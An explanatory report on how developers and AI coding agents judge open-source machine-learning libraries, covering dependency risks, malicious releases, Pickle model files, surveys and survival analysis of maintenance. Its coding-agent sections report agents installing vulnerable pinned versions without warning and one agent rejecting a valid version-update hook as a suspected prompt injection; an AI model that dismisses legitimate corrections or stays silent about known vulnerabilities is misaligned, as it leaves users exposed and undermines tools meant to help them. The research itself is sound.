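# Trust signals for choosing open-source machine-learning libraries

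## What can go wrong when a project depends on a machine-learning library?

Machine-learning libraries are collections of ready-made code for preparing data and for building, training and running models. The two most widely used for deep learning, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source, so anyone may read, copy and use their code for free. Thousands of smaller libraries that extend them are also open source. A developer who adopts one of these libraries relies on code written by strangers, usually without reading it. The developer judges it by what is visible from outside: when the code last changed, how its maintainers (the people with the right to change it or publish releases) respond to problem reports, which vulnerabilities are on record, how many people use it and who backs it. Researchers have compared many of these signs with how the software turned out, though more often for general-purpose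 packages than for machine-learning libraries.

### How a project comes to run other people's code

Developers keep a library's source code, its history and their discussions in a repository, usually on the website GitHub. Each recorded change to the code is a commit. From time to time the maintainers make a release, which the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines as a snapshot of the project with a version number. They turn the snapshot into a package and upload it to a package registry, where other people can download it. Most machine learning uses the language Python, whose main registry is PyPI; JavaScript's is npm. When a user types "pip install torch", the program pip downloads PyTorch from PyPI and installs it. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, distinguishes a library, which is a collection of functions, from a package, which is the unit in which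 people distribute it, but most developers use the two words loosely.

The code in a library's GitHub repository is close to what pip will install, but not necessarily identical. Maintainers build PyPI and npm packages themselves, on their own machines or on outside build services, and the registries have no authoritative record of how they did it (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, 2026). Even an honest build may add generated files or rewrite version numbers. About a third of PyPI packages also do not name a repository in their metadata (Gao, He and colleagues, *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, 2023).

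A dependency is outside software that a project needs to run, and most packages have some. A package's metadata lists its dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions. When pip installs a package, it also installs those dependencies, then whatever they need in turn. The ones a project lists itself are direct dependencies, and the ones that arrive through another dependency are transitive.

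*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) describes a real case involving the Python package scppin. If a project lists scppin as a dependency, pip also installs igraph, a network-analysis package that scppin needs. The igraph package includes a copy of libxml2, a compiled library that igraph's build process took from a version of Red Hat's Linux system. The project's author chose only scppin but gets all three. The copy of libxml2 had a publicly known vulnerability, and a chain of function calls led from scppin to the faulty function.

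Machine-learning dependency trees have the same structure and can be much wider. Gao and colleagues used PyPI's records from November 2021 to find every package that depended on PyTorch or TensorFlow, either directly or through other packages. PyTorch's tree had 3,278 packages and TensorFlow's had 2,567. In PyTorch's tree, 943 packages depended on torchvision, which adds tools for working with images.

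### Four separate risks

A library can lose its maintainers. Development of the deep-learning frameworks CNTK and Chainer stopped when they could not keep up with their rivals. The code of such a library still runs at first, but problems start when a new version of Python or a new graphics chip requires a change that nobody makes, or when someone finds a flaw and nobody fixes it. A library with no commits for some stated period is inactive, but it is abandoned only if it will never have a maintainer again. A small library that does its one job well may be inactive for years without harm to anyone.

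A library can also crash or compute the wrong answer. Yang and Cai (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications*, examined 216 bugs in the C code of Python projects. About a third (32.4%) made the program crash or quit, by far the most common symptom, and memory errors accounted for roughly three-quarters of those failures. The sample came from GitHub projects of all kinds, so the percentages are only a rough guide to machine-learning libraries. As an example from machine learning, the release notes *pypi torch 2.13.0* describe a build of PyTorch for AMD's graphics chips that works on a system image containing AMD's software but fails on a plain one.

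Unlike a crash, a slightly wrong number may go unnoticed because training continues. The model then comes out worse than it should, or a published result is false. PyTorch (2026) introduced a debugging mode in version 2.10 partly for this reason. With it, a developer runs two versions of a model on the same input and looks for the operation where their intermediate results first differ.

The third risk is an accidental vulnerability, a mistake that an attacker can exploit. Many are recorded as CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalogue, or in security advisories, which describe the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2022) collects 596 vulnerabilities from TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn, Pandas and NumPy. Numeric errors made up 184 of them and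 memory errors 179. The most common single type, with 135 cases, was integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space the program has set aside for it.

Four of those five libraries had no CVEs when the researchers gathered their data in September 2021. The researchers had to search commit messages for security-related wording and read the candidates by hand, which gives a generous count. It includes 27 cases of insufficient numerical precision, which many developers would call wrong results rather than security flaws. The boundary is blurry in numerical code because the same overflow can produce a wrong result, crash the program or give an attacker access, depending partly on who supplies the input.

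Finally, an attacker can publish a malicious release, a version of the package that contains harmful code. Solarin and colleagues distinguish two routes. In a build compromise, the attacker tampers with the tools or scripts that produce the package. In a publishing compromise, the attacker steals a maintainer's credentials and uploads a package directly. Either way, users download a package that does not match the source code others have reviewed.

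One defence is to rebuild the package from its source and compare the result with the published version. The same researchers tried this automatically on 34,005 packages from four registries. Among ordinary PyPI packages, 49.1% could be rebuilt, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched the published file, apart from differences that do not affect the code. Overall, about 32% of the packages were rebuilt and matched. The failures are no sign of tampering, since the most common cause in a sample of mismatches was a slightly different version of a build tool or dependency. But for most of these packages, an outsider could not use this method to tell a clean release from one that had been tampered with.

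Reducing one of the four risks can increase another. Updating to the newest version usually brings the latest security fixes, but also any new bugs. Staying on an old version avoids those bugs and any malicious release published since, but keeps every vulnerability that the maintainers have since fixed.

### What sets machine-learning libraries apart

For speed, developers typically write a machine-learning library's heavy arithmetic in languages such as C and C++ rather than Python, and compile it into machine instructions, or native code. Yang and Cai put the native share at 23% for SciPy, 38% for NumPy, 42% for PyTorch and 57% for TensorFlow. The packages are also large. *MiniTensor* (2026), a paper on a deliberately small 2.6 MB library, lists 887.9 MB for a Linux package of PyTorch 2.8.0 and 620.7 MB for TensorFlow 2.20.0. Developers of PaddlePaddle, another framework, told Gao and colleagues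 that packages get this large mainly because they include several versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its graphics processors (GPUs).

All this makes the libraries harder to check. Someone who reads only the Python files misses much of the code that will run. PyPI packages with compiled parts also pass the rebuild test far less often than pure Python ones, because the output depends on the compiler and its settings. Some packages also bundle outside compiled libraries, like libxml2 in the earlier example. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only about 2% of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages do this, yet the bundled libraries reach 28% of packages through transitive dependencies. Vulnerability scanners often misreport these bundled copies. Some ignore them, while others raise false alarms because they overlook fixes that a Linux distributor has already made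 to the copy.

Deep-learning libraries also depend closely on the GPU, its driver, CUDA and the version of Python. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (2022) describes a developer whose installation of TensorFlow could not recognise the graphics card. That version needed a card with "compute capability" 3.0, NVIDIA's grade for its chips' features, but the developer's card had 2.1. Such mismatches still occur. PyTorch 2.11 moved its standard PyPI package from CUDA 12 to CUDA 13, and according to the release notes *pypi torch 2.11.0*, people with only CUDA 12 drivers may get errors from a plain "pip install torch".

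PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) states that there are no ready-made packages for NVIDIA's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chips from version 2.15. Owners of those chips must stay on version 2.14 or earlier, or compile PyTorch themselves. So a library can do very well on every public measure even though convenient support has ended for some of its users.

Libraries in the same family also constrain one another. Until September 2026, anyone who upgraded PyTorch had to install a new version of torchvision too. Gao and colleagues looked at 83 packages that had dropped TensorFlow and whose developers had left some explanation for doing so. The most common reason was incompatibility, with 23 cases. These were mostly because TensorFlow came as three packages for different hardware, and installing one overwrote another.

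Model files carry a risk that has little to do with the library's own code. Developers share trained models as files, especially on the website Hugging Face, and one popular format is Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call Python functions by name with arguments from the file. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs malicious code when someone loads the model. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid this because they hold only data, and PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that permits only functions on an approved list.

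*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. That figure covers only new repositories, and downloads of Pickle models were growing shortly before then. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads of repositories with Pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Developers who convert a model to Safetensors also often leave the Pickle version beside it, as *PickleBall* (2025) notes. A developer can therefore choose a library carefully and still run hostile code by loading a Pickle model with it.

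The last difference is how fast the libraries change. PyTorch planned a release every two months for 2026, up from one a quarter. Version 2.10, released in January, contained 4,160 commits from 536 contributors. By 2 September the project had reached version 2.14, so a team that had adopted 2.10 in January was four releases behind. Version 2.14 contained 2,995 commits made since 2.13, and PyTorch (2026) marked most of its new features "API Unstable", meaning that the way programs call them may still change.

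### What makes a trust signal useful

Nobody can check all this directly for every library they use. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, separate trustworthiness, a property of the software, from trust, a person's belief about it. They list nine kinds of evidence that could feed such a belief, including security, code quality, documentation, release cadence and reputation. A trust signal is an observable fact about a library that people use as a stand-in for a quality that is hard to check. Whether a signal deserves any weight depends on three tests.

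First, a trust signal needs to appear before the outcome it is meant to predict. A notice that a project has ended may be accurate, but it comes too late for a team that adopted the library last year. A study that records the signal and the outcome on the same day cannot show that the signal came first, because the outcome may have produced it.

The second test is whether the signal still predicts the outcome among libraries of similar size and popularity. Large, popular projects tend to have more commits, more contributors and more people looking for flaws. OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that grades security practices from 0 to 10. Albrecht and Reitmann cite a study in which projects with better Scorecard ratings had more reported vulnerabilities, probably because popular projects attract more scrutiny.

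Some packages carry a provenance record, which states the commit and build process they came from. In the rebuilding experiment by Solarin and colleagues, PyPI packages with these records passed the rebuild test far more often than others. This is a correlation, meaning that the two things occur together. The gap was already 39.9 percentage points when the researchers tested both groups without using the records. Letting their program read the records raised the pass rate of the packages that had them by only 3.6 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from something else, which the researchers take to be the build and release habits of projects that adopt such records. A hidden cause that affects both the signal and the outcome is called a confounder.

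The record still helps predict which packages will pass the test, so a developer who wants one that passes does better to pick a package with a record. Popularity does not seem to explain this, since downloads had little relationship with the results. A signal can often help a developer choose a library without causing the result it predicts, but it has to add something to what the developer could already guess from the library's size and fame.

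The third test is whether the signal is hard to fake. Provenance records predict well now, when few projects have them (between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry) and those that do seem to be the careful ones. If developers began choosing libraries by these records, careless projects would have a reason to add one and change nothing else, and the records would become less predictive. A star on GitHub, the site's equivalent of a "like", is easy to fake because it takes one click. A history of answered problem reports is harder to fake because it takes years of work, although an attacker who steals an established maintainer's account gets that history without doing the work.

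## What do developers and their coding agents look at when they choose a library?

Some researchers ask developers what they look at when they choose a library. Others infer this from records of which libraries developers picked, which can reveal habits that nobody mentions in a survey. Most of this research covers web and business software rather than machine learning. AI coding agents now make many library choices too. A coding agent takes a task in plain language, then edits files and runs commands until the task is complete.

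### What developers say

*What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab, 2023) surveyed JavaScript developers whose own npm packages had many dependencies, since these developers had presumably chosen packages many times. The survey reached 895 developers, and 118 replied. Each rated 17 factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation came first with an average of 4.65, followed by downloads (4.30) and GitHub stars (3.97). The absence of vulnerabilities came fourth, and 62% considered it important.

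Respondents were more divided on how much the frequency of new releases (3.48) and new commits (3.33) mattered. A project website ranked near the bottom, as did badges, the small images on a project's front page that show, for example, whether its tests pass. Some respondents said they also gave a package extra credit if a large company such as Google or Facebook supported it.

For *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (2020), Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues interviewed 16 developers at companies in fields from banking to microscope imaging. They drew up a list of 26 factors and asked 115 other people how much influence each one had. The share who chose "high influence" was 62% for maturity and stability, 55% for usability, 51% for documentation, 45% for the licence, 44% for active maintenance and 39% for security. Only 30% chose it for popularity, and 3% for release frequency.

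The gap between popularity's influence here and its greater influence in the JavaScript survey is smaller than it seems. Another 59% of respondents said popularity had a low or moderate influence, so about nine in ten gave it at least some. Nearly all 16 interviewees also mentioned it. The interviewers had asked them to discuss only real, recent cases, and people may notice popularity more when they describe an actual decision than when they rate its influence in general. The npm registry is also unusually large, with over a million packages by 2022, so JavaScript developers may need a quick way to narrow their options.

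Developers who agree that a factor matters may still measure it differently. Eleven of the 16 interviewees mentioned active maintenance. One looked at the volume of contributions, others at the date of the last release, and another at whether people were fixing bugs. One said a project with no activity for a year was dead. Another was happy to use a year-old version of Hibernate, a Java database library, and saw frequent updates as a nuisance.

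Developers don't necessarily trust a library for the same reasons they adopt it. For *TrustSECO*, Jansen (2021) interviewed 12 software professionals at organisations that included a bank, a news broadcaster and a defence ministry. They were asked first what they consider when they select a package, and later what makes them trust it. Nine named documentation as a reason to adopt, but only three named it as a reason to trust. Six named compatibility with their existing software and three named the licence as reasons to adopt, but nobody named either as a reason to trust. The number of users, by contrast, got five mentions as a reason to adopt and six as a reason to trust. Overall, the interviewees based their trust more on the people around the code than on the code itself, and other common reasons they gave were an active community, the contributors and a company behind the project.

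The answers also changed with the question. When Jansen asked what made them trust a package, none of the 12 developers mentioned known vulnerabilities. When 11 of them heard about a planned trust score and said what they wanted in it, four mentioned them. What developers say they look at therefore depends partly on whether the researcher asks for memories, opinions or wishes. The sample is too small for the exact counts to mean much.

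Only three of the 12 worked under a formal selection procedure. At the defence ministry, for example, staff first put a new package in an isolated area and analyse it by hand and with automated tools. Most of the others discussed the choice with their team and relied on common sense.

*A systematic literature review on trust in the software ecosystem* (Hou and Slinger Jansen, 2023) covers 112 papers. It divides trust factors into intrinsic ones, which belong to the software itself, such as code quality and vulnerabilities, and extrinsic ones, such as reputation, popularity and the licence. Most of the papers discuss intrinsic factors, but people choosing software still prioritise some extrinsic ones. Hou and Jansen attribute this to convenience, since anyone can look up a star count while code quality is hard to measure. They ranked the factors by how many papers mention them, so the ranking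 shows what interests researchers, not which factors predict good software. They found no clear evidence, for instance, that projects with more contributors have better quality.

The gap between what people value and what they do is largest for security. Hou and Jansen, drawing on interviews by Larios Vargas and colleagues, report that engineers consider security important but do not check it themselves before adopting a library. The engineers rely on the community to find problems and record them in public databases.

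Some developers may hardly compare libraries at all. *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (2024) cites an earlier survey in which developers generally had no explicit reasoning behind their choice and used whatever did the immediate job. Although many studies had examined individual factors, *How do people decide?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 24 professionals, still described how people select libraries as relatively unknown.

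There are no separate results for people who work in machine learning among the JavaScript developers, the 115 survey respondents or Jansen's interviewees. The closest group is the 6% of Larios Vargas and colleagues' respondents, about seven people, who worked in scientific development. Documentation and popularity probably matter to machine-learning developers too. Compatibility may matter more to them than to web developers, because deep-learning libraries are closely tied to particular hardware.

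### What they choose

Mujahid and colleagues also tested the developers' beliefs against package data. They took the 6,924 npm packages that more than 100 other packages directly depend on, and ranked them by their number of direct dependents. They labelled the top fifth "highly selected" and the bottom fifth "not highly selected". After they removed packages with missing data, 2,527 remained. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes a package's odds of being in the top group when the other factors stay the same. Given one random package from each group, the model scores the highly selected one higher about 74% of the time.

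The table compares developers' rankings of some of the factors with how strongly each was linked to selection in the data. Both rankings cover 15 factors because the researchers dropped forks and watchers, which were too closely correlated with stars.

| Factor | Rank in survey | Rank in package data | Link with being highly selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 1 | 6 | Positive |
| Downloads | 2 | 1 | Positive |
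| Stars | 3 | 2 | Positive |
| Vulnerabilities | 4 | 4 | Positive |
| Release frequency | 5 | 12 | Not significant |
| Commit frequency | 6 | 11 | Not significant |
| Closed issues | 7 | 3 | Positive |
| Contributors | 12 | 10 | Negative |
| Badges | 15 | 5 | Positive |

The sharpest conflict in the table is over vulnerabilities, even though they are fourth in both rankings. Developers said they wanted packages without vulnerabilities, but in the data, packages with a higher share of vulnerable versions were more likely to be highly selected. Popular packages attract extra scrutiny, which is a likelier explanation than developers seeking out flaws. The measures also differed, since the survey question was about whether a package depends on vulnerable code, while the data covered vulnerabilities in the package's own versions.

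Developers gave closed issues (problem reports and requests that the maintainers have dealt with or dismissed) a middling rank and badges the lowest, yet both were clearly linked to selection. The frequency of commits and releases was not clearly linked to selection once the model accounted for the other factors. Developers may still consider recent activity, because every package in the study had over 100 dependents. The study therefore compared successful packages with very successful ones, and both groups probably contained few of the dead projects that developers reject at first glance.

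Downloads had by far the strongest link to selection, but this is partly circular. The researchers measured a package's selection by how many other packages depend on it, and npm downloads the package each time someone installs one of those dependents. Stars and closed issues can also increase after a package becomes popular, and the study measured everything at about the same time.

Ma, Mockus and colleagues (2019), in *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers*, handled the timing better and studied developers closer to machine learning. These were users of R, a language for statistics and data science, who had to choose between two ways of handling tables of data, data.table and tidy. The researchers searched public code histories covering more than 46 million projects to find when projects first used either one. For each choice, they reconstructed the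 conditions just beforehand, including how many projects already used each option and how quickly its maintainers responded to issues.

Developers were more likely to adopt an option when its maintainers responded quickly, when more projects already used it, and when the question-and-answer site StackExchange had more high-quality questions about it. They also tended to choose an option if software they already used depended on it or if people they had worked with used it. Few people in a survey would say they chose a library because a former collaborator had. The study compared only two options, so it is hard to separate the effect of quick responses from the effects of other changes in either project over the same years.

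Both studies measure which libraries developers pick. Neither shows that the popular choices turned out safer, better maintained or more accurate.

### How coding agents make the choice

An agent that needs some functionality can write the code itself, use a library the project already has, or add a new one. If it adds one, it must choose a package and version and record them in the manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies. In Python, this is often requirements.txt or pyproject.toml.

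The usual tests of coding agents check whether the finished program works, and a program can work perfectly well with a redundant or vulnerable dependency. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, propose a test called DepDec-Bench to cover this gap. They have designed it but not yet built it. It has four kinds of task:

- The project already has a suitable library, and the agent should use it.
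- The project lacks something it needs, and the agent should add an approved library.
- A new library would do the job, but the agent should manage without it.
- The agent has to change a version and should avoid those with known vulnerabilities.

In one example, the agent must fix a program's date handling without adding a dependency. It passes if it uses a date library already in the project, and fails if it adds another or writes its own date parser. Each task would come in two versions, one that states the dependency rules and one that omits them. Comparing an agent's results on the two versions would show whether it makes sensible choices unprompted or only follows instructions.

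Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes that coding agents and people proposed in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Among the agents' changes, 45% added a dependency, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version.

When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. A patched version was available in 86.58% of the agents' cases. The agents' vulnerable choices also took more work to fix, because 36.8% of them required upgrading to a new major version of the dependency, compared with 12.9% for people. Such an upgrade usually breaks some existing code. Overall, the agents' pull requests introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, while people's introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

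The comparison between agents and people is weak because their tasks were not matched. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents. Many of the human pull requests may have been routine upgrades of a whole project, which fix many old vulnerabilities at once. The finding that agents pick vulnerable versions when patched ones exist does not depend on this comparison. The data cover seven registries and similar services, with no separate figure for machine-learning packages.

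### Versions recalled from training data

One reason for poor version choices is that a language model's knowledge stops when its training data ends, so an agent that writes a version number from memory will often name one that was current then. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) measured how often this happens and built a tool to prevent it.

They call a dependency stale if its manifest entry rules out the latest release. When the latest version of the Python package requests is 2.34.2, the entry "requests==2.31.0" makes the dependency stale because it allows only version 2.31.0, while "requests>=2.31.0" does not because it also allows any later version.

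The researchers wrote 60 tasks around the ten most downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems, including PyPI and npm. Each prompt describes a feature without mentioning a dependency. One asks for a Python project that does "heavy numerical array and matrix computations", which an agent would naturally build with NumPy. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did each task three times.

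In about a fifth of the 180 runs without YUL, the agents added no dependency. Among the runs that added one, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). More than half of these cases came from GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on a repository. Both agents wrote an old version every time they used it, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. GitHub Actions has no command that looks up and adds the current version, so the agents relied on memory. Excluding the GitHub Actions runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

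Neither agent declared a stale version in any of its PyPI runs (21 for Opus and 23 for DeepSeek). They mostly used the command "uv add", which looks up the newest release on PyPI, and sometimes wrote an open-ended range. This is the most relevant result for machine learning, since most of its libraries are on PyPI, and it is much more reassuring than the overall rates. With an open-ended range, however, the installer may still select an older version if the newest does not work with the computer's version of Python.

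YUL works through a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. When the agent is about to save a manifest or run an install command, YUL reads the dependencies and looks up each one's latest release in the registry. If an entry is stale, YUL blocks the action and gives the agent the current version, and the agent tries again. In the researchers' example, YUL rejects all three lines that an agent writes in requirements.txt. The first line pins NumPy to 1.26.4, but the latest version is 2.5.4. The second limits pandas to versions below 3, but the latest is 3.0.6. The third lists "numpyfast", a package that doesn't exist. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for an agent to install it.

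With YUL on, the agents still began with a stale version in 42 Opus runs and 54 DeepSeek runs, coincidentally the same counts as without it. After YUL's correction, 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release. In the two DeepSeek failures, the agent rejected the message as a suspected prompt injection (an instruction an attacker plants in text the agent reads) because the suggested versions were newer than its training data. Two of the three Opus failures involved a kind of manifest entry that YUL does not read.

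In the remaining Opus failure, the agent deliberately chose an older version for compatibility. Both agents also picked an old version of a package for the language Go because later versions needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. A careful developer might do the same, but the study counts these choices as stale.

The study also did not check whether the stale versions had known vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. This correlation may arise partly because teams that neglect updates neglect other precautions too.

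### Versions that someone else has pinned

The project's files often already specify which version of a library to use, so the agent does not choose it. A pin is an entry that allows exactly one version. Developers use pins so that everyone who installs a project gets the same software, and researchers use them to make results reproducible. But a pin can also keep a vulnerable version in use for years.

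Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether agents object when a project pins vulnerable versions of its dependencies. They prepared Python projects that pinned ten widely used packages, including requests and Jinja2, to versions with published CVEs. They told the agents to read the project's files, install the dependencies and confirm that the setup worked. Nine combinations of agent software and model tried each package three times and installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs.

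Only Claude Opus 4.8 warned the user, and always after the installation. It named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 15 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned it. Bagmar and Saraf count every run as a failure, which is a little too strict for the runs that included a warning. A vulnerable package usually does no harm until an attacker finds a way to exploit it, so a warning immediately after installation still leaves time to change the version.

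The models could describe these CVEs when asked about them directly. In a separate test with one package, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 2 of 10 runs, and in all 10 when it was instructed to check every pinned version against known CVEs. Users can therefore get a check by asking for one, at least with this model and package.

The installer can also affect whether an agent warns about vulnerabilities. In another experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 vulnerable packages with pip, which gives no warning about vulnerabilities, and neither model mentioned any. JavaScript's npm lists known vulnerabilities after installing a package. With npm, Opus passed the warning on in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one. Machine-learning developers mostly use Python, so their agents will usually get no such warning.

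### Is the latest version the safest?

Most developers are somewhat more cautious than YUL's design, which assumes that the newest release is the best choice. In *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics*, Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2023) looked at how other packages depend on 112,452 npm packages. They used semantic versioning, a convention in which the first part of a version number goes up when a release may break existing code. For 54.2% of the packages, most dependents followed a balanced strategy, which typically means accepting new features and fixes automatically, but not a new major version. For 29.3%, most dependents were more permissive, and for 6.7%, most were more restrictive. The rest had no majority strategy.

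Restrictive update strategies delay security fixes, while permissive ones can let in breaking changes or even an attack. Javan Jafari and colleagues describe an attack on ua-parser-js, an npm package with six to seven million downloads a week. The attacker took over its maintainer's account and published versions that stole cookies and browser passwords. Projects that accepted new releases automatically could have installed these versions, which pinning an earlier version would have prevented.

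In such a case, YUL would make matters worse, because it checks that a package exists and that the version is the newest, but not who published it or what it contains. While the registry listed the malicious version as the latest, YUL would block an agent that tried to pin the last clean version and direct it to the malicious one. Because a new release may be malicious, some teams wait several days before installing it (a later section examines this precaution). Sharma and colleagues consider the delay a drawback, because the project goes without the latest fixes. Both concerns are legitimate, since a malicious release is most dangerous when it is new and nobody has noticed it, while an old version becomes riskier as people find and publish more of its flaws.

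Avoiding known vulnerabilities does not always require the newest version. Singla and colleagues found that a bug-fix or minor upgrade was enough to reach a patched version in 58% of the cases where agents had chosen a vulnerable one. A more sensible rule than "always the latest" would be to choose a version that has no known vulnerabilities, has been public for at least a few days and works with the rest of the project. An urgent fix for a serious flaw would justify skipping the wait.

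For machine-learning libraries, the last condition can be decisive. Ready-made PyTorch packages stop supporting some older NVIDIA chips from version 2.15. On a computer with one of those chips, an agent is right to pin version 2.14, but YUL would reject that choice as soon as 2.15 became the latest release.

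## Does recent activity show that a library will stay maintained?

Developers who adopt a library need it to stay maintained, and they commonly guess whether it will from its recent activity. Among popular projects, most that look active still look active a year later. But many finished libraries look abandoned by the usual measures, and a recent commit is weaker evidence of future maintenance than it seems.

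### Four measures of activity

The simplest measure is the number of days since the last commit. Researchers usually choose a threshold, such as 180 days or a year, and call every project above it inactive. They often count only commits to the default branch, the main line of a repository's code, so they miss unfinished work on other branches. Any commit also resets the count to zero, even one that only corrects a typo.

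Commits per month measure the volume of work, but they depend heavily on developers' habits. One developer records every small change separately, while another combines a week's work into a single commit. Release cadence, or how often a new version comes out, is closer to what users receive, but a long gap between releases may mean little. *Revealing the value of Repository Centrality in lifespan prediction* (He, Ye and Zhou, 2024) points out that React, one of the most popular projects on GitHub, had not published a new version for 18 months.

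The fourth measure is the archived flag. Archiving a GitHub repository makes it read-only, so people can still copy the code but cannot report problems or propose changes. GitHub has offered this option only since 2017, and many owners instead put a notice in the README, the file shown on a repository's front page.

These notices are hard to find automatically. In *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020) searched the READMEs of 5,783 popular projects for phrases such as "deprecated" and "no longer supported". They found such phrases in 451 READMEs, but only 112 of these referred to the whole project. Most of the others referred to one outdated part of the code. Even a genuine notice may mean only that the project has moved to another repository, as it did in one of the 112 cases.

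He and colleagues gathered 51,677 GitHub projects whose owners had archived them or declared them deprecated. Half had lasted less than 1,673 days, or about four and a half years. That figure leaves out projects still running, including the longest-lived ones, so it does not show how long a new library is likely to last.

### Counting projects that have not ended yet

Survival analysis can handle libraries that are still active when researchers collect their data. Medical researchers use it because some patients are still alive when a study ends, and nobody knows how much longer they will live. Statisticians call these patients censored, and the same term applies to the libraries that are still active. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,066 popular Python projects between 2005 and the start of 2018, about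 62% of which were censored.

The standard method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It gives S(t), the estimated probability that a project is still active at age t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

The product has one factor for each age, up to t, at which at least one project became inactive. In each factor, n is the number of projects that were active and under observation just before that age, and d is the number of those that became inactive at that age. Each factor is the share of the n projects that stayed active past that age.

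Suppose researchers observe five libraries, A to E. Four become inactive at different ages. Library C is 30 months old and still active when the data end.

| Age in months | What happens | n | d | S(t) from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A becomes inactive | 5 | 1 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 24 | B becomes inactive | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 30 | C is censored | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 42 | D becomes inactive | 2 | 1 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
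| 60 | E becomes inactive | 1 | 1 | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |

The median survival time is the age at which S(t) first falls to 0.5 or below, which here is 42 months. Library C counts as active at 12 and 24 months, then leaves the calculation without lowering S(t). Excluding C would have reduced the median to 24 months, and treating it as inactive from month 30 would have reduced it to 30 months, so both shortcuts make libraries look shorter-lived than they are.

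The method assumes that censored projects have the same prospects as other projects of the same age. It also becomes unreliable at high ages, when few projects remain. In the example, the estimate halves at 42 months because one library stopped being maintained.

Robinson and colleagues found that projects with more than one commit a day were abandoned more often than slower projects during roughly their first 46 months, and lasted longer only after that. They think the early losses come from many short-lived projects that developed rapidly and then stopped. Frequent commits in a young library therefore don't guarantee that it will stay maintained.

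About 65% of projects that published major releases survived to around 120 months, while fewer than 20% of projects without a major release survived to the end of the study. Part of this difference arises because a project that ends after a few months has had little time to publish a major release.

### How long machine-learning tools stay active

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to robustness tools, which test whether a model still gives good answers when its input is noisy or an attacker has altered it. The study covered 11 tools from an earlier comparison and 17 selected from 334 candidates found on GitHub. A tool counted as active if its default branch had at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Of the 28 tools, five were active, 22 were inactive and one was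 archived.

The researchers left the archived tool out of the survival estimate. For the other 27, the median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92.44% of tools were still active at one year old, and 30.42% at five years. These estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they are based on so few tools.

The paper also gives a second, less favourable set of figures, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% still active at five years. The medians differ by 5.9 months, or almost exactly 180 days, so the second set probably treats a tool as ending at its last commit, while the first uses the day it crossed the threshold.

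Most of the 22 tools counted as inactive under the 180-day threshold would also count as inactive under any other common threshold. According to the researchers' list of last commits, at least 16 had gone more than a year without a commit, and at least 12 had gone more than two years.

Owotogbe and colleagues also compared the active and inactive tools on 12 measures, most of them counts of activity over the previous 24 months. Six differed clearly even after correction for the number of tests: total commits, commits by the busiest developer, number of contributors, closed issues, closed pull requests and merged pull requests. The median number of commits was 144 for active tools and zero for inactive ones.

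The comparison doesn't show that many commits and contributors keep a tool going. It is partly circular, because commits also determine whether a tool is labelled active. A tool with no commits in 24 months cannot be active under a 180-day rule, and a tool with a recent commit must have at least one contributor. Merging a pull request normally adds commits too. Closed issues are less affected, since maintainers can close an issue without changing any code. But the measures and the label cover overlapping periods, so the study cannot show that the activity came first. A fairer test would record each tool's activity in 2022 and 2023, then check which tools were still active in 2026.

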